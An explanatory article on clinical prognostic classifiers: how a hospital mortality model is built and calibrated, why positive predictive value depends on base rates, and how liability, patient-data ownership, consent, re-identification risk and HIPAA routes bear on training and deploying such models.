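# Legal and ethical issues in clinical machine learning: data ownership, liability for wrong predictions, and barriers to deployment

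## Prognostic classifiers and the legal questions they raise

A prognostic classifier is a computer model that sorts patients by their predicted risk of a future event, such as death within 30 days, sudden deterioration on the ward, readmission to hospital or a need for prolonged care. The model learns from the records of earlier patients, and clinicians use its output to decide whom to watch closely, whom to treat first and sometimes with whom to discuss the end of life. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 70% of American hospitals use AI to predict how inpatients' health will change or what risks they face.

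Prognostic classifiers raise legal questions about who controls the records a model learns from, who must permit their use, and who, if anyone, pays when a wrong prediction contributes to an injury. How these disputes are resolved depends a good deal on what the classifier does with a record and how often it errs.

### From old records to an alert

Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues built a fairly typical classifier at Duke University Health System in North Carolina to predict death during a hospital stay (*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, 2020). They began with 43,180 past admissions from 2014 and 2015, and counted a patient as having died if the discharge field read "expired". From each record they took 57 items that staff had entered before the order to admit the patient, covering demographics, laboratory results, vital signs and drugs. They turned these into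 195 numbers, such as the lowest, highest and average value of a test. They left missing results marked as missing, since knowing that nobody measured a patient's blood sugar, for example, can tell you something about the patient.

The software then built a long series of small decision trees to find combinations of these numbers that were associated with death. Each tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The team trained the model on three quarters of the admissions and tested it on the rest, because a model can closely fit the cases it was trained on and still do badly on new ones.

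A further step, called calibration, adjusted the raw scores to match observed death rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should die. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would keep the ranking the same but make the predictions badly wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who lived. For the Duke model, this was between 84% and 89%, depending on the hospital and the year.

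In live use, the model ran at five every morning and estimated the risk for each patient admitted the day before. For two months in 2019, the team stored these estimates without showing them to clinicians, in what is known as a silent trial.

Someone has to choose the alert threshold, the predicted risk above which the system flags a patient. In the Duke figures, with 100 admissions a day, a threshold of 1% would catch 88% of the deaths but produce about 40 alerts a day, some 38 of them false. A threshold of 25% would produce only one or two alerts a day, and 41% of the flagged patients would die, but the model would miss about three quarters of the deaths. No threshold eliminates both false alerts and missed deaths. The choice determines which patients will bear the mistakes, so it is a clinical and ethical decision even if it looks like a technical one.

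### The example hospital

An example hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 die within 30 days. Its classifier for predicting these deaths has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the classifier flags, so it flags 800 of the 1,000 who die and misses 200. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves unflagged, so it leaves 17,100 of the 19,000 survivors unflagged and raises false alerts for the other 1,900.

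| | Die within 30 days | Survive 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,900 | 2,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 17,100 | 17,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event. Here it is 800 divided by 2,700, or about 30%. Among unflagged patients, the death rate is 200 divided by 17,300, or about 1.2%. An alert therefore raises a patient's estimated risk of death from the 5% average to about 30%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1.2%. The staff see about seven alerts a day, of which five concern patients who will live.

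Many people find the 30% surprisingly low for a classifier that is right about 80% of the dying and 90% of the rest. The reason is that survivors outnumber deaths by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among survivors yields more patients than a large success rate among the dying. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and a death rate *p*, the general formula is

PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)).

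If the death rate were 2% instead of 5%, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of only 14%. Brajer and colleagues observed this effect. Between their 2014–2015 test data and the silent trial, the death rate fell from 3.0% to 1.6%, and the positive predictive value at a fixed sensitivity of 60% fell from 12% to 8.5%. So a hospital that buys a classifier based on another hospital's results may get many more false alerts for each death it correctly predicts, even if the software works correctly.

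Overall accuracy, the figure vendors are likely to advertise, is of little help. The example classifier is correct for 89.5% of patients, but a rule that flagged nobody would be correct for about 95%. Cios and Moore (2002), in *Uniqueness of medical data mining*, made much the same objection to accuracy in medicine, that a single total hides where the errors fall.

*Development and evaluation of a machine learning prediction model for short-term mortality* (Wändell, Wierzbicka and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts death within 30 days for patients with diabetes or high blood sugar who came to emergency departments in southern Sweden. Across four groups defined by age and sex, sensitivity was 86% to 97% and specificity was 86% to 94%. The test data for the four groups add up to 5,620 flagged visits, of which 1,938 (34%) were followed by death within 30 days.

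None of this makes the classifier defective. A 30% risk of death means that about seven of every ten flagged patients in the example hospital will live. One patient's survival after an alert, or death without one, shows very little about the model's quality.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

Engineers tend to use "prediction" for any unknown that a model estimates, including a disease the patient already has. Medicine distinguishes diagnosis from prognosis. In the reporting standard *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a diagnostic model estimates the probability that a condition is present now, and a prognostic model the probability that an event will occur within some period.

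A diagnosis describes the patient's present condition, so a later test can confirm or refute it, as a biopsy can for a suspected lung tumour. A prognostic classifier estimates the risk of an event that has not happened yet, and clinicians treat the patient in the meantime. The estimate therefore depends on which treatment the patient is assumed to receive. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of Covid-19 models, explains that a model that ignores later treatment gives the risk under the treatment that patients in the training data received. If doctors then treat people differently because of the prediction, the prediction no longer holds, which the review calls the "prediction paradox".

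Suppose the alerts help the example hospital save 200 of the 800 flagged patients who would otherwise have died. The hospital will then record 2,700 alerts and 600 deaths among the flagged patients. The classifier's measured positive predictive value will drop from 30% to 22% and its sensitivity from 80% to 75%, because the 200 patients it helped save no longer count as correct predictions.

The reverse can also happen, and it is more troubling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because their predicted survival is short, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. They die sooner than before, which widens the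 survival gap between the two groups and improves the model's discrimination. The mathematical proof covers a simplified case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. It shows that using a model can harm patients while the model still discriminates well, but it does not establish how often this happens in hospitals.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers its artificial lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not get it, and dies. The death then enters the data for the next version of the model, which will predict even lower survival for such patients. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether the 9% was right.

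### The five headings of 2002

Lawyers and ethicists had listed problems in this field well before hospitals had working classifiers at the bedside. Krzysztof Cios, a computer scientist, and G. William Moore, a pathologist, wrote their 2002 position paper to warn data miners from other fields what to expect in medicine. They started from the premise that medicine collects data primarily to care for the individual patient, and only secondarily for research. Almost everything a developer does with hospital records is therefore secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than treating the patient the records describe. Cios and Moore grouped the ethical, legal and social issues under five headings.

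- **Data ownership.** In legal theory the owner of a thing is the person entitled to sell it. Since people consider the sale of human data unseemly, it was unclear whether patients, physicians or insurers owned the records.
- **Fear of lawsuits.** Physicians hesitated to hand over records that might be turned against them.
- **Privacy and security of human data.** Patients speak frankly to doctors because they expect secrecy. Removing names for good protects that trust, but it also stops a researcher who finds a treatable disease in the data from warning the patient. Cios and Moore distinguished four forms of data along this line, from anonymous to fully identified.
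- **Expected benefits.** Researchers had to show the ethics committee some expected benefit even when the records carried no names. Frivolous analysis was out of bounds.
- **Administrative issues.** Federal privacy rules were bringing in contracts with outside users, access controls, backup plans and staff training, which researchers elsewhere would find stifling.

Under the second heading, Cios and Moore feared mainly that data miners would find what looked like malpractice in the records and set off an investigation, rather than that a patient would sue over a wrong prediction. The apparent malpractice might often be a missing entry or a copying error, and a bad outcome does not prove negligence. But the investigation would still take up the provider's time and cause worry, and Cios and Moore asked what providers got in return for the risk. They described American medicine as litigious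 and repeated, without testing it, the claim that lawsuits and defensive testing accounted for most of a 30% gap in cost between the United States and comparable countries.

Concern about lawsuits over the predictions themselves came later. In *Uniqueness of Medical Data Mining*, a follow-up under the same main title, Cios, Krawczyk and colleagues (2019) expected that diagnosis by AI would "sooner or later be subject to lawsuits". They asked whether the responsible person would be the physician who relied on the system, the data scientist who designed the algorithm, the engineer who programmed it, or the nurse or technician who collected the data, and whether anyone could prove fault in some cases. The 2002 concern was about patients in the old records, whose past care might look bad on inspection, while the 2019 concern was about future patients, whose care depends in part on the model's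 output. A hospital that trains and runs its own classifier has reason to worry about both.

### Who is involved, and under what law

Patients are involved both as sources of data and as subjects of predictions, and these are usually different people. The clinician sees the alert and decides what to do. The hospital buys or builds the classifier, sets the threshold and tells staff how to respond. The developer builds the model and may be the hospital itself. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, Richwine and colleagues found that 74% had models from the company that supplies their record system, 68% had models from other companies and 55% had some of their own. Some insurers pay for patients' care, and others cover clinicians and hospitals against claims. Regulators decide, within limits, what may go on the market. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) notes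 that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees software that meets the definition of a medical device, which leaves out some of the AI in health care.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner (2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*) that health care providers remain the liable party in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. The American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group, wants to change this. It holds that physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm, as reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

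Three bodies of law mainly determine how the loss is divided. One is negligence, the breach of a duty of care that causes harm. A clinician's conduct is judged against the standard of care, meaning the care that a reasonably competent clinician would give in the same circumstances. The family of one of the 200 unflagged patients who die might argue that the doctor should have seen the danger without an alert. One of the 1,900 survivors who were falsely flagged might complain that the alert prompted a harmful treatment. In either case the claimant has to show, beyond the bad outcome itself, that somebody's conduct fell short and that this caused the injury.

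Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm that a defective product causes, so it concerns the product rather than the clinician's conduct. Cios and colleagues assumed that software is a product and that this law would apply even where nobody could determine why an algorithm had failed. It is hard to decide whether a classifier is defective, because one with 80% sensitivity will miss 200 deaths a year in the example hospital while working exactly as its developer described.

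Contract law governs what the parties have promised one another. A licence between developer and hospital may specify what the software is for and who makes the final decision, and it may contain an indemnity clause, by which one party agrees to bear another's losses. In an Alabama wrongful-death suit over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, according to Bettelheim, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Patients have usually had no part in negotiating these agreements, and physicians may have had none either. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association's liability framework specifically targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

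## Settling who owns patient data and the models built from it

A licence between a hospital and a developer can pass on only the rights that one of them already holds. For a prognostic classifier, those rights start with the patient records, whose ownership is unsettled. Cios and colleagues wrote in 2019 that data belong to the patient, who shares them with a physician. They then asked who owns the data after anonymisation, and listed the patient, the physician, the data miner, the hospital, the lead researcher and the funding agency as candidates. The question is hard partly because people use "own" for four different rights.

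### Four rights called ownership

Title is ownership of the record itself, whether on paper or on a server. Access is the right to see the record and have mistakes corrected. Control is the power to permit or refuse a use, such as training a classifier. The right to proceeds is a claim on money made from the data. Cios and Moore's test of ownership, the right to sell, treats title, control and proceeds as one right, but in practice different people hold them.

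| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Usually the provider; state law varies and is often unclear | A matter for each member state | Usually the NHS body or practice that keeps the record |
| Access and correction | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Control | Patient, for some uses of identifiable records | Patient, in part; many uses need no consent | Patient, in part; very little over anonymised data |
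| Proceeds | Whoever holds the data and can contract over them | The same, with some protection for makers of databases | The same, with some protection for makers of databases |

In the United States, ownership of patient data depends on state law, and *Much Ado About Data Ownership* (Evans, 2011) found that most states had not defined it clearly. Among those that have, New Hampshire deems the medical information in a provider's records to be the patient's property, South Carolina makes the physician the owner of the records, and Virginia assigns them to the health care entity that maintains them. Evans also cited a list of four states (Alaska, Colorado, Florida and Georgia) that recognised property rights in genetic information. Florida's statute, quoted in *Sharing the Gold with the Mountain* (Col, 2025), makes the results of a DNA test the "exclusive property of the person tested".

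Ownership of a medical record under state law determines less than one might expect. A patient in New Hampshire cannot take the hospital's only copy of her chart, and a physician in South Carolina who owns the chart must still give the patient a copy because HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, requires it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients rights over their data without using the term ownership. Patients can obtain their data, correct them, sometimes have them erased and, as Cios and colleagues mention, take them elsewhere. Under a separate EU law, anyone who has invested substantially in assembling a database can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting large parts of it. This right may be of limited use to a hospital, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that money spent on creating the data, as opposed to collecting and checking them, does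 not count towards that investment.

In Britain, The Independent's *Patient may not see records* (1994) reported a Court of Appeal decision that treated a public health body as the owner of its medical records. A 1990 statute had given patients a right to see records made from November 1991 onwards, unless this was likely to cause them serious harm, and later data-protection law extended the right to older records. These rules are hard to apply to electronic records. *Big Data and the Ownership in Data* describes a British dispute in which an IT company tried to keep a client's database until the client paid its fees. The Court of Appeal ruled against the company because only tangible property can be held as security in this way.

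Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) propose closing this gap with a rule that a person possesses data when they control at least one copy, and that anyone who interferes with that possession can be liable. Under this rule, a hospital possesses the data in its records system, and a patient possesses whatever she has downloaded. The rule would help a hospital whose files an intruder has wrecked, but it would not let a patient veto what the hospital does with its own copy.

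### What the courts have decided

Lawyers usually start from a case about tissue. John Moore had leukaemia, and in October 1976 surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles removed his spleen. According to his complaint, his doctor, David Golde, had already arranged to take parts of it for research and did not tell him. Moore travelled from Seattle to give further samples until 1983. Golde meanwhile developed a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, and the university patented it. One biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

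In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California held that Moore could sue Golde for failing to disclose his research and financial interests before obtaining consent. It rejected the claim for conversion, the civil wrong of interfering with another person's property. The court reasoned that Moore had not expected to keep his cells, that state law sharply limited what patients could do with removed tissue, and that the patented cell line was "factually and legally distinct" from the cells themselves. The majority also worried that, because conversion does not require fault, researchers who had received samples in good faith could be liable for a failure of consent they knew nothing about.

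The majority left open the possibility that removed cells could sometimes be property, but records differ from cells because a hospital can copy a record without taking anything away from the patient. The duty to disclose is also limited. The court accepted that a doctor who has no research plans when recommending a procedure has not compromised the patient's medical interests. Most clinicians whose notes end up in a training set years later probably had no such plans.

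English judges reached a similar result through the law of confidence. Source Informatics wanted prescribing information from pharmacists, without patients' identities, to help drug companies target their marketing. The Department of Health called such schemes a breach of confidence, and the High Court agreed. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in December 1999, after a challenge that the General Medical Council and the Medical Research Council also supported (Richards, 2000, *Court sanctions use of anonymised patient data*). According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), the court held that a patient has "no proprietorial claim" to the prescription form or the information on it, and no right to control its use as long as privacy is not at risk.

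The ruling protects a data holder only if the anonymisation works. Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence* points out that the judges did not discuss data-protection law, which has grown much stricter since. Relying on the ruling, a health minister told Parliament in April 2000, in an answer about genetic data, that effectively anonymised data were no longer confidential (Hansard, 2000). By July the department had dropped its application to the House of Lords, and the minister explained in Hansard that further litigation would not be in the public interest.

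Vermont tried to restrict by statute a similar trade, in which pharmacies sold records of what individual doctors prescribed and drug companies used them to tailor sales visits. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011) explains that, without the doctor's consent, pharmacies could not sell this information or disclose it for marketing, and manufacturers could not use it for marketing. Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* describes a split among appeals courts over such laws. One court upheld the Maine and New Hampshire laws as limits on conduct, while another struck down Vermont's as a limit on speech.

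In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Vermont law by six votes to three. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)* quotes Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". It also notes that Vermont allowed similar information to be used for medical research and for the state's own programme of educating prescribers. These exceptions hurt Vermont's case. The records identified doctors, so the court did not have to decide how far a state may go to protect patients. Kennedy suggested that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances would have stood a better chance. A state that let hospitals share de-identified records with universities but not with companies would still invite the same challenge.

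In the fourth case, the University of Chicago gave Google the records of every adult it had treated from January 2010 to June 2016, to build prognostic classifiers that predict readmission and other events. The records had no direct identifiers but included dates of service and free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, sued on behalf of all the patients. His admission form said that research might have commercial value and that he would receive no compensation. In its privacy notice, however, the hospital promised to obtain written permission before any sale of his medical information.

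In return for the records, the university received a perpetual licence to use the trained models and their predictions for internal, non-commercial research. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that this licence appeared to be payment in kind, so the exchange could plausibly be a "sale" under HIPAA even if the university kept ultimate ownership of the records. The judge found no support for Dinerstein's claim to a property interest in his health data. She still dismissed the contract claim because, as Mondaq (2020) explains, he had no adequate theory of damages and no property right on which to base a royalty.

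The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal in July 2023 but changed the reason, a result that the Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) lists as "affirmed as modified". Federal courts hear only claimants who have suffered a concrete injury, and the judges found none. Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) summarises how each theory failed:

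- Google had promised not to identify anyone, and Dinerstein did not allege that it had tried, so the risk to his privacy was speculative.
- A broken promise without a resulting harm was not enough.
- He could not show that he had lost money, and Google's or the university's gain was not his loss.

The appeals court did not decide whether the hospital owned the records, whether the exchange was lawful, or whether a licence to use a model makes the transfer of records a sale. On the last question, the only ruling in the case is the trial judge's provisional one. A patient whom a company had re-identified would have a stronger case. State courts set their own rules on who may sue and might hear even a claim like Dinerstein's. *Health Care AI and Patient Privacy* (2024) therefore warns that hospitals may face legal challenges over work with for-profit companies even when the shared data do not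 explicitly identify anyone.

### Should patients have property rights?

No court in these cases gave patients a property right in their records, so those who want one have turned to legislatures. Their practical argument is that ownership would give patients bargaining power. A patient who is being admitted signs whatever form the hospital hands her, and the hospital can share de-identified records whether or not she agrees. If she owned the data, a developer would have to deal with her, or with an agent acting for many patients. The legal scholar Mark Hall, whose proposal Evans discusses, thought patients could license their rights to firms that assemble complete histories from scattered records. Ownership might then increase the supply of data.

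Supporters also appeal to fairness and respect. Col compares companies that profit from health data to prospectors who take gold from a mountain, and argues that keeping all the proceeds feels wrong when the mountain is a living person. Some would say it is wrong even when the sums are trivial, because nobody asked the patients.

Opponents answer that requiring individual consent would damage the data. A hospital with 100,000 past admissions would have to trace the patients or their heirs, and any of them could hold out for a better price. Losing one record rarely affects a classifier, but losing many of the same kind does. Evans contrasts this with a typical drug trial, which needs 600 to 3,000 volunteers and can go ahead without those who refuse.

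Suppose that 10% of survivors in the example hospital withhold their records, and that 40% of the patients who die had withheld theirs or have families who withhold them. The training data would then contain 17,100 survivors and 600 deaths, a death rate of 3.4% instead of 5%. A classifier calibrated to these data would underestimate the average risk by about a third, and the error would also affect patients who shared their records.

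Evans argues that ownership would not give patients the veto its supporters want. Governments can take private property for public use if they pay for it, and they can often restrict its use without paying when public health is at stake. Evans expects that American courts would allow the taking of patient-owned data for medical research, including commercial research. Compensation is based on market value, which is arguably zero for a patient who refuses all research. Existing privacy rules work in much the same way, starting from consent but allowing exceptions for certain uses, so a long legislative fight for ownership would leave patients roughly where they are now.

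Evans gives part of a good reply to this. A taking requires some public purpose, whereas the federal rules she examined allowed research without consent and did not require it to benefit the public. Property law might therefore add a safeguard. Evans would rather write a public-use test into the privacy rules, which seems simpler.

Col's "quasi-property" proposal would let patients claim payment but not veto research, so nobody could hold out for better terms. Patients could claim only from companies that turn raw data into something usable, and only once those companies earned substantial sums. Col can point to *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute*, a 2003 case in which a court rejected a conversion claim but let a claim for unjust enrichment proceed. However, the claimants there had contributed far more time and resources than an ordinary donor, and most hospital patients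 have not.

Sharing revenue with patients may also be impractical because each payment would be so small. If a classifier trained on 100,000 admissions earned $2 million and patients were due 5% of it, they would receive one dollar per admission, which might not cover the cost of sending it. Evans similarly argues that raw records are worth little until somebody has linked and organised them.

The remaining consideration is respect for patients. The majority in *Moore* thought that disclosure and informed consent protect a patient's dignity directly, without property rights. Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented, objected that a right to refuse is only half of what an owner has, because it does not let the patient demand a share of the proceeds in return for consent. He was right, but when records are used in bulk, each patient's share is worth so little that there is a better case for giving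 patients as a group a say in the terms and a return on the proceeds.

### Who owns the trained model

Ownership of a model is easier to settle than ownership of a record because somebody made the model, but "the model" can mean several things. The agreement between Google and the University of Chicago distinguished the software that trains a model, the trained model (its numerical parameters, arranged in a mathematical form) and the predictions it computes from an input. Copyright protects program code, but it is doubtful that it covers parameters calculated by a computer, since no person wrote them. A patent may cover a new technical method, and Google applied for one on a system that combines health records and predicts medical events.

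Trade secret law is often the main protection for a model's parameters. It covers information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not stop a rival from independently training a similar model, and the protection ends if the parameters are published. It also gives developers a reason to withhold details that a hospital needs to check the model.

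Patients would struggle to claim ownership of a model just because it was trained on their records. The majority in *Moore* treated the cell line as a product of inventive effort, distinct from the patient's cells, and a court could treat a trained model the same way. The analogy is weaker if someone could extract pieces of the training data from the model.

The rights of a hospital and a developer depend mostly on the licence between them. The University of Chicago's licence covered internal, non-commercial research, which on a literal reading would not include running alerts on a ward. A hospital can therefore supply the records and still have to pay for the classifier. Licences also commonly fail to cover updates. If the example hospital recalibrates a bought model on its own patients, the hospital and the developer may each believe they own the improved version.

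### Hospital shares and benefit sharing

Some hospitals take shares in a developer instead of a fee. In 2018 Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center gave a start-up, Paige.AI, exclusive rights to use its archive of about 25 million pathology slides. The hospital and several people connected with it had stakes in the company, and its pathologists objected when ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported the arrangement. Holding shares in a developer gives a hospital a financial reason to buy the developer's classifier and evaluate it favorably, and gives a doctor a conflict of interest much like Golde's.

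Shares can also become worth very little. Sensyne Health, a British company, gave NHS trusts shares and promised them royalties in return for access to anonymised records. It nearly ran out of money and left the London stock market in 2022.

Benefit sharing is meant to give patients as a group something in return for their data. In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of geneticists, suggested that profit-making companies give 1% to 3% of their annual net profit to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work. Evans recounts that the legal scholar Marc Rodwin went further and proposed public ownership of de-identified patient data. Under British government principles from 2019, NHS organisations should seek fair terms for the health service as a whole and avoid exclusive deals over raw data.

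The most useful benefit that a classifier's developer can offer in return for patient records may be the classifier itself, free or at a discount for the hospitals whose patients' records trained it. In the United States, the *Dinerstein* trial court's reading of "sale" means that a hospital receiving a model in exchange for identifiable records may need each patient's written authorisation. The hospital's lawyers should therefore review the exchange before anyone describes it as benefit sharing.

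### When a model must be deleted

A developer that obtained records improperly may have to destroy the models built from them as well as the records themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required this of several companies. Its 2021 order required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to destroy facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled a case over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. It agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from them and pay $1.5 million.

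These were settlements with particular companies, and they do not establish that every model trained on improperly obtained or used data must be deleted. The FTC's authority over such practices also generally excludes non-profits, which include many American hospitals. But a commercial developer could still be ordered to delete a classifier, and a hospital that depends on that classifier could lose it through no fault of its own.

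In Europe, the first question is whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A regulator that finds the training unlawful can impose a fine, order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if lesser measures are not enough, order it to delete the model. An organisation that deploys another developer's model should first check whether it was trained lawfully. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use.

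A hospital classifier built from decision trees, like Duke's, is probably easier to defend as anonymous than a large language model trained on free text, because it stores cut-off points rather than notes. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. That may help some hospitals that receive a model from elsewhere, but it does not help the developer that still holds the records.

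Removing one patient's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting her row in a table, because every training record slightly shapes the model's parameters. The reliable method is usually to retrain the model without her record. A developer can do this only if it has kept a list of which records were used to train each version of the model.

### When the data holder is sold

23andMe, a consumer genetic-testing company with about 15 million customers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its database was among its most valuable assets. The drug company Regeneron won an initial auction with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. More than two dozen states sued to stop any sale of genetic data without each customer's express consent. The court approved the sale to TTAM in June, and TTAM promised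 to honour the existing privacy policy and customers' right to delete their data.

American bankruptcy law restricts sales of customers' information that conflict with a company's own privacy policy, but this company's policy had always allowed the information to be transferred in a sale or bankruptcy. Customers could still ask the company to delete their data, and company executives told Congress that about 1.9 million had done so by June. Deletion could not remove data from research that was already complete.

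HIPAA did not generally apply to 23andMe, which was not a hospital. Hospital records have more protection, though they too can pass to a buyer if the hospital is sold. Patient data is less secure with a developer, which may hold de-identified copies and a trained model that its creditors will want to sell. Promises in a data agreement are most useful if they also bind the buyer.

### What to put in writing

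Before any records leave the hospital's system, the hospital and the developer should have written answers to the following questions.

Rights in the data:

- Who holds title to the records under the law that applies, and on what authority is the hospital sharing them?
- Which uses may the developer make of them, and may it combine them with other data or try to identify anyone?
- When must it return or destroy its copies, and what happens to them if it is sold or becomes insolvent?

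Rights in the model:

- Who owns the code, the parameters, the predictions and any version adjusted to local patients?
- Does the hospital's licence cover patient care as well as research, and does it survive the developer's sale or failure?
- Which records trained which version, and who pays for retraining or a replacement if a regulator orders deletion?

Rights in the proceeds:

- What does the hospital receive in money, shares, discounts or use of the model, and could any of it turn the transfer into a sale?
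- Which staff and board members have a financial interest, and who has told the patients?
- What share, if any, goes to patients collectively, and who decides how to spend it?

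## Getting permission to use patient records and keeping them confidential

A hospital needs legal authority to train a classifier on a patient's record, no matter who owns the record. The kind of authority it needs depends mostly on how easily someone could identify the patient from the record, and on whether the law treats the project as patient care, hospital management or research.

### Four forms of patient data

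Cios and Moore sorted patient data into four forms:

- **Anonymous** data never carried an identity. A pathologist might keep a block of tissue from an autopsy, for instance, without writing down whose it was.
- **Anonymized** data had identifiers that somebody later removed for good.
- **De-identified** data have a code in place of the identifiers, and an ethics board can set conditions for reversing it.
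- **Identified** data still show who the patient is. Cios and Moore thought they called for written consent and close review.

Under American law, patient data can count as de-identified even if the hospital keeps a key to the code. But European law treats coded data as "pseudonymised", which means they are still personal data when held by anyone who can reverse the code.

Permanently removing identifiers is the safest choice for privacy, but it rules out the warnings to patients that Cios and Moore had in mind. A developer checking the example hospital's data might notice a scan report that mentions a lung nodule, with no sign that anyone followed it up. The hospital could identify and call the patient only if it had kept a code linking her to the report.

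Cios and Moore gave two more reasons for keeping a code. Researchers sometimes need to check a doubtful entry against the original chart, and they need to spot patients who appear twice. Duplicates are a particular problem for a classifier because the same patient can end up in both the training and test data and make the model look better than it is.

Anyone who obtains the key to coded records can identify every patient. Patients and their families may also find a call from a stranger intrusive. Cios and Moore mention a prominent researcher who called a dead patient's family to verify some data, which the rules for minimal-risk research did not allow. It is usually better for the hospital to keep the key and for the patient's own doctor to make any call.

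### How few details identify a patient

Removing names does less than one might expect. Take a postcode with 25,000 residents. Two sexes and 80 years of birth dates give 2 × 365.25 × 80, or about 58,400 combinations. If births are evenly spread, the chance that no other resident shares a given person's combination is

(1 − 1/58,400)^24,999 ≈ 0.65.

So roughly 65% of residents are the only person in the postcode with their sex and birth date. Sex and birth year give only 160 combinations, each shared by about 156 people. In 2006 the computer scientist Philippe Golle got a similar result from the 2000 US census, estimating that sex, birth date and ZIP code singled out 63% of Americans.

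To identify a person whose details are unique, an attacker still needs a list that links those details to names, such as an electoral roll, and some reason to think that the person is in the data.

Hospital records make patients easier to identify because they contain dates that other people know. The example hospital admits about 55 patients a day. If their birth years were spread evenly over 80 years, about 71% of them would be the only patient admitted that day with their sex and birth year. The true share would be lower because admissions cluster among older people, but a neighbour who remembers when the ambulance came would still have a good chance of finding the right record. The dates of service in the records that the University of Chicago gave Google were sensitive for this reason.

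Cios and Moore warned that a determined attacker can learn more from a database when one institution repeatedly releases updated versions of it. They also warned that pooled data are only as secure as the least careful contributor's procedures.

### Routes under American law

HIPAA covers most American hospitals and the companies that handle identifiable records for them. It offers several routes for a classifier project.

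| Route | What the hospital needs | What the data may include |
|---|---|---|
| Patient authorization | A signed form from each patient | Whatever the form covers |
| Waiver | Approval from an ethics board or privacy board | Identifiers, if the research needs them |
| Limited data set | A data use agreement with the recipient | Exact dates, ages, towns and ZIP codes, but no names, street addresses or record numbers |
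| De-identification by list (safe harbor) | Removal of 18 kinds of identifier, and no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone | Years but no exact dates, and only broad areas |
| De-identification by expert | A qualified expert's documented finding that the risk of identification is very small | Whatever the expert approves |
| Health care operations | A purpose such as improving the hospital's own care | Identifiers, if the work needs them |

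Authorization gives patients the most say and suits a study that enrols them as they arrive, but it is rarely practical for a large set of past admissions.

For research on old records, the usual alternative is a waiver. The rule text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* allows an institutional review board (the American name for a research ethics board) or a privacy board to waive all or part of the authorization requirement. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal, that the researchers have a plan to protect and eventually destroy the identifiers, and that they could not practicably do the research without the waiver or without the identifiable data. Separate rules on human research exempt many studies of existing records from full ethics review, but this exemption does not remove the need for a HIPAA waiver.

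NIH, the federal medical research agency, lists two narrower routes. One lets researchers look at records while preparing a study, for example to count how many deaths the records include. The other covers research solely on the records of people who have died. It isn't enough for training a classifier that predicts death, because the model also needs the records of survivors.

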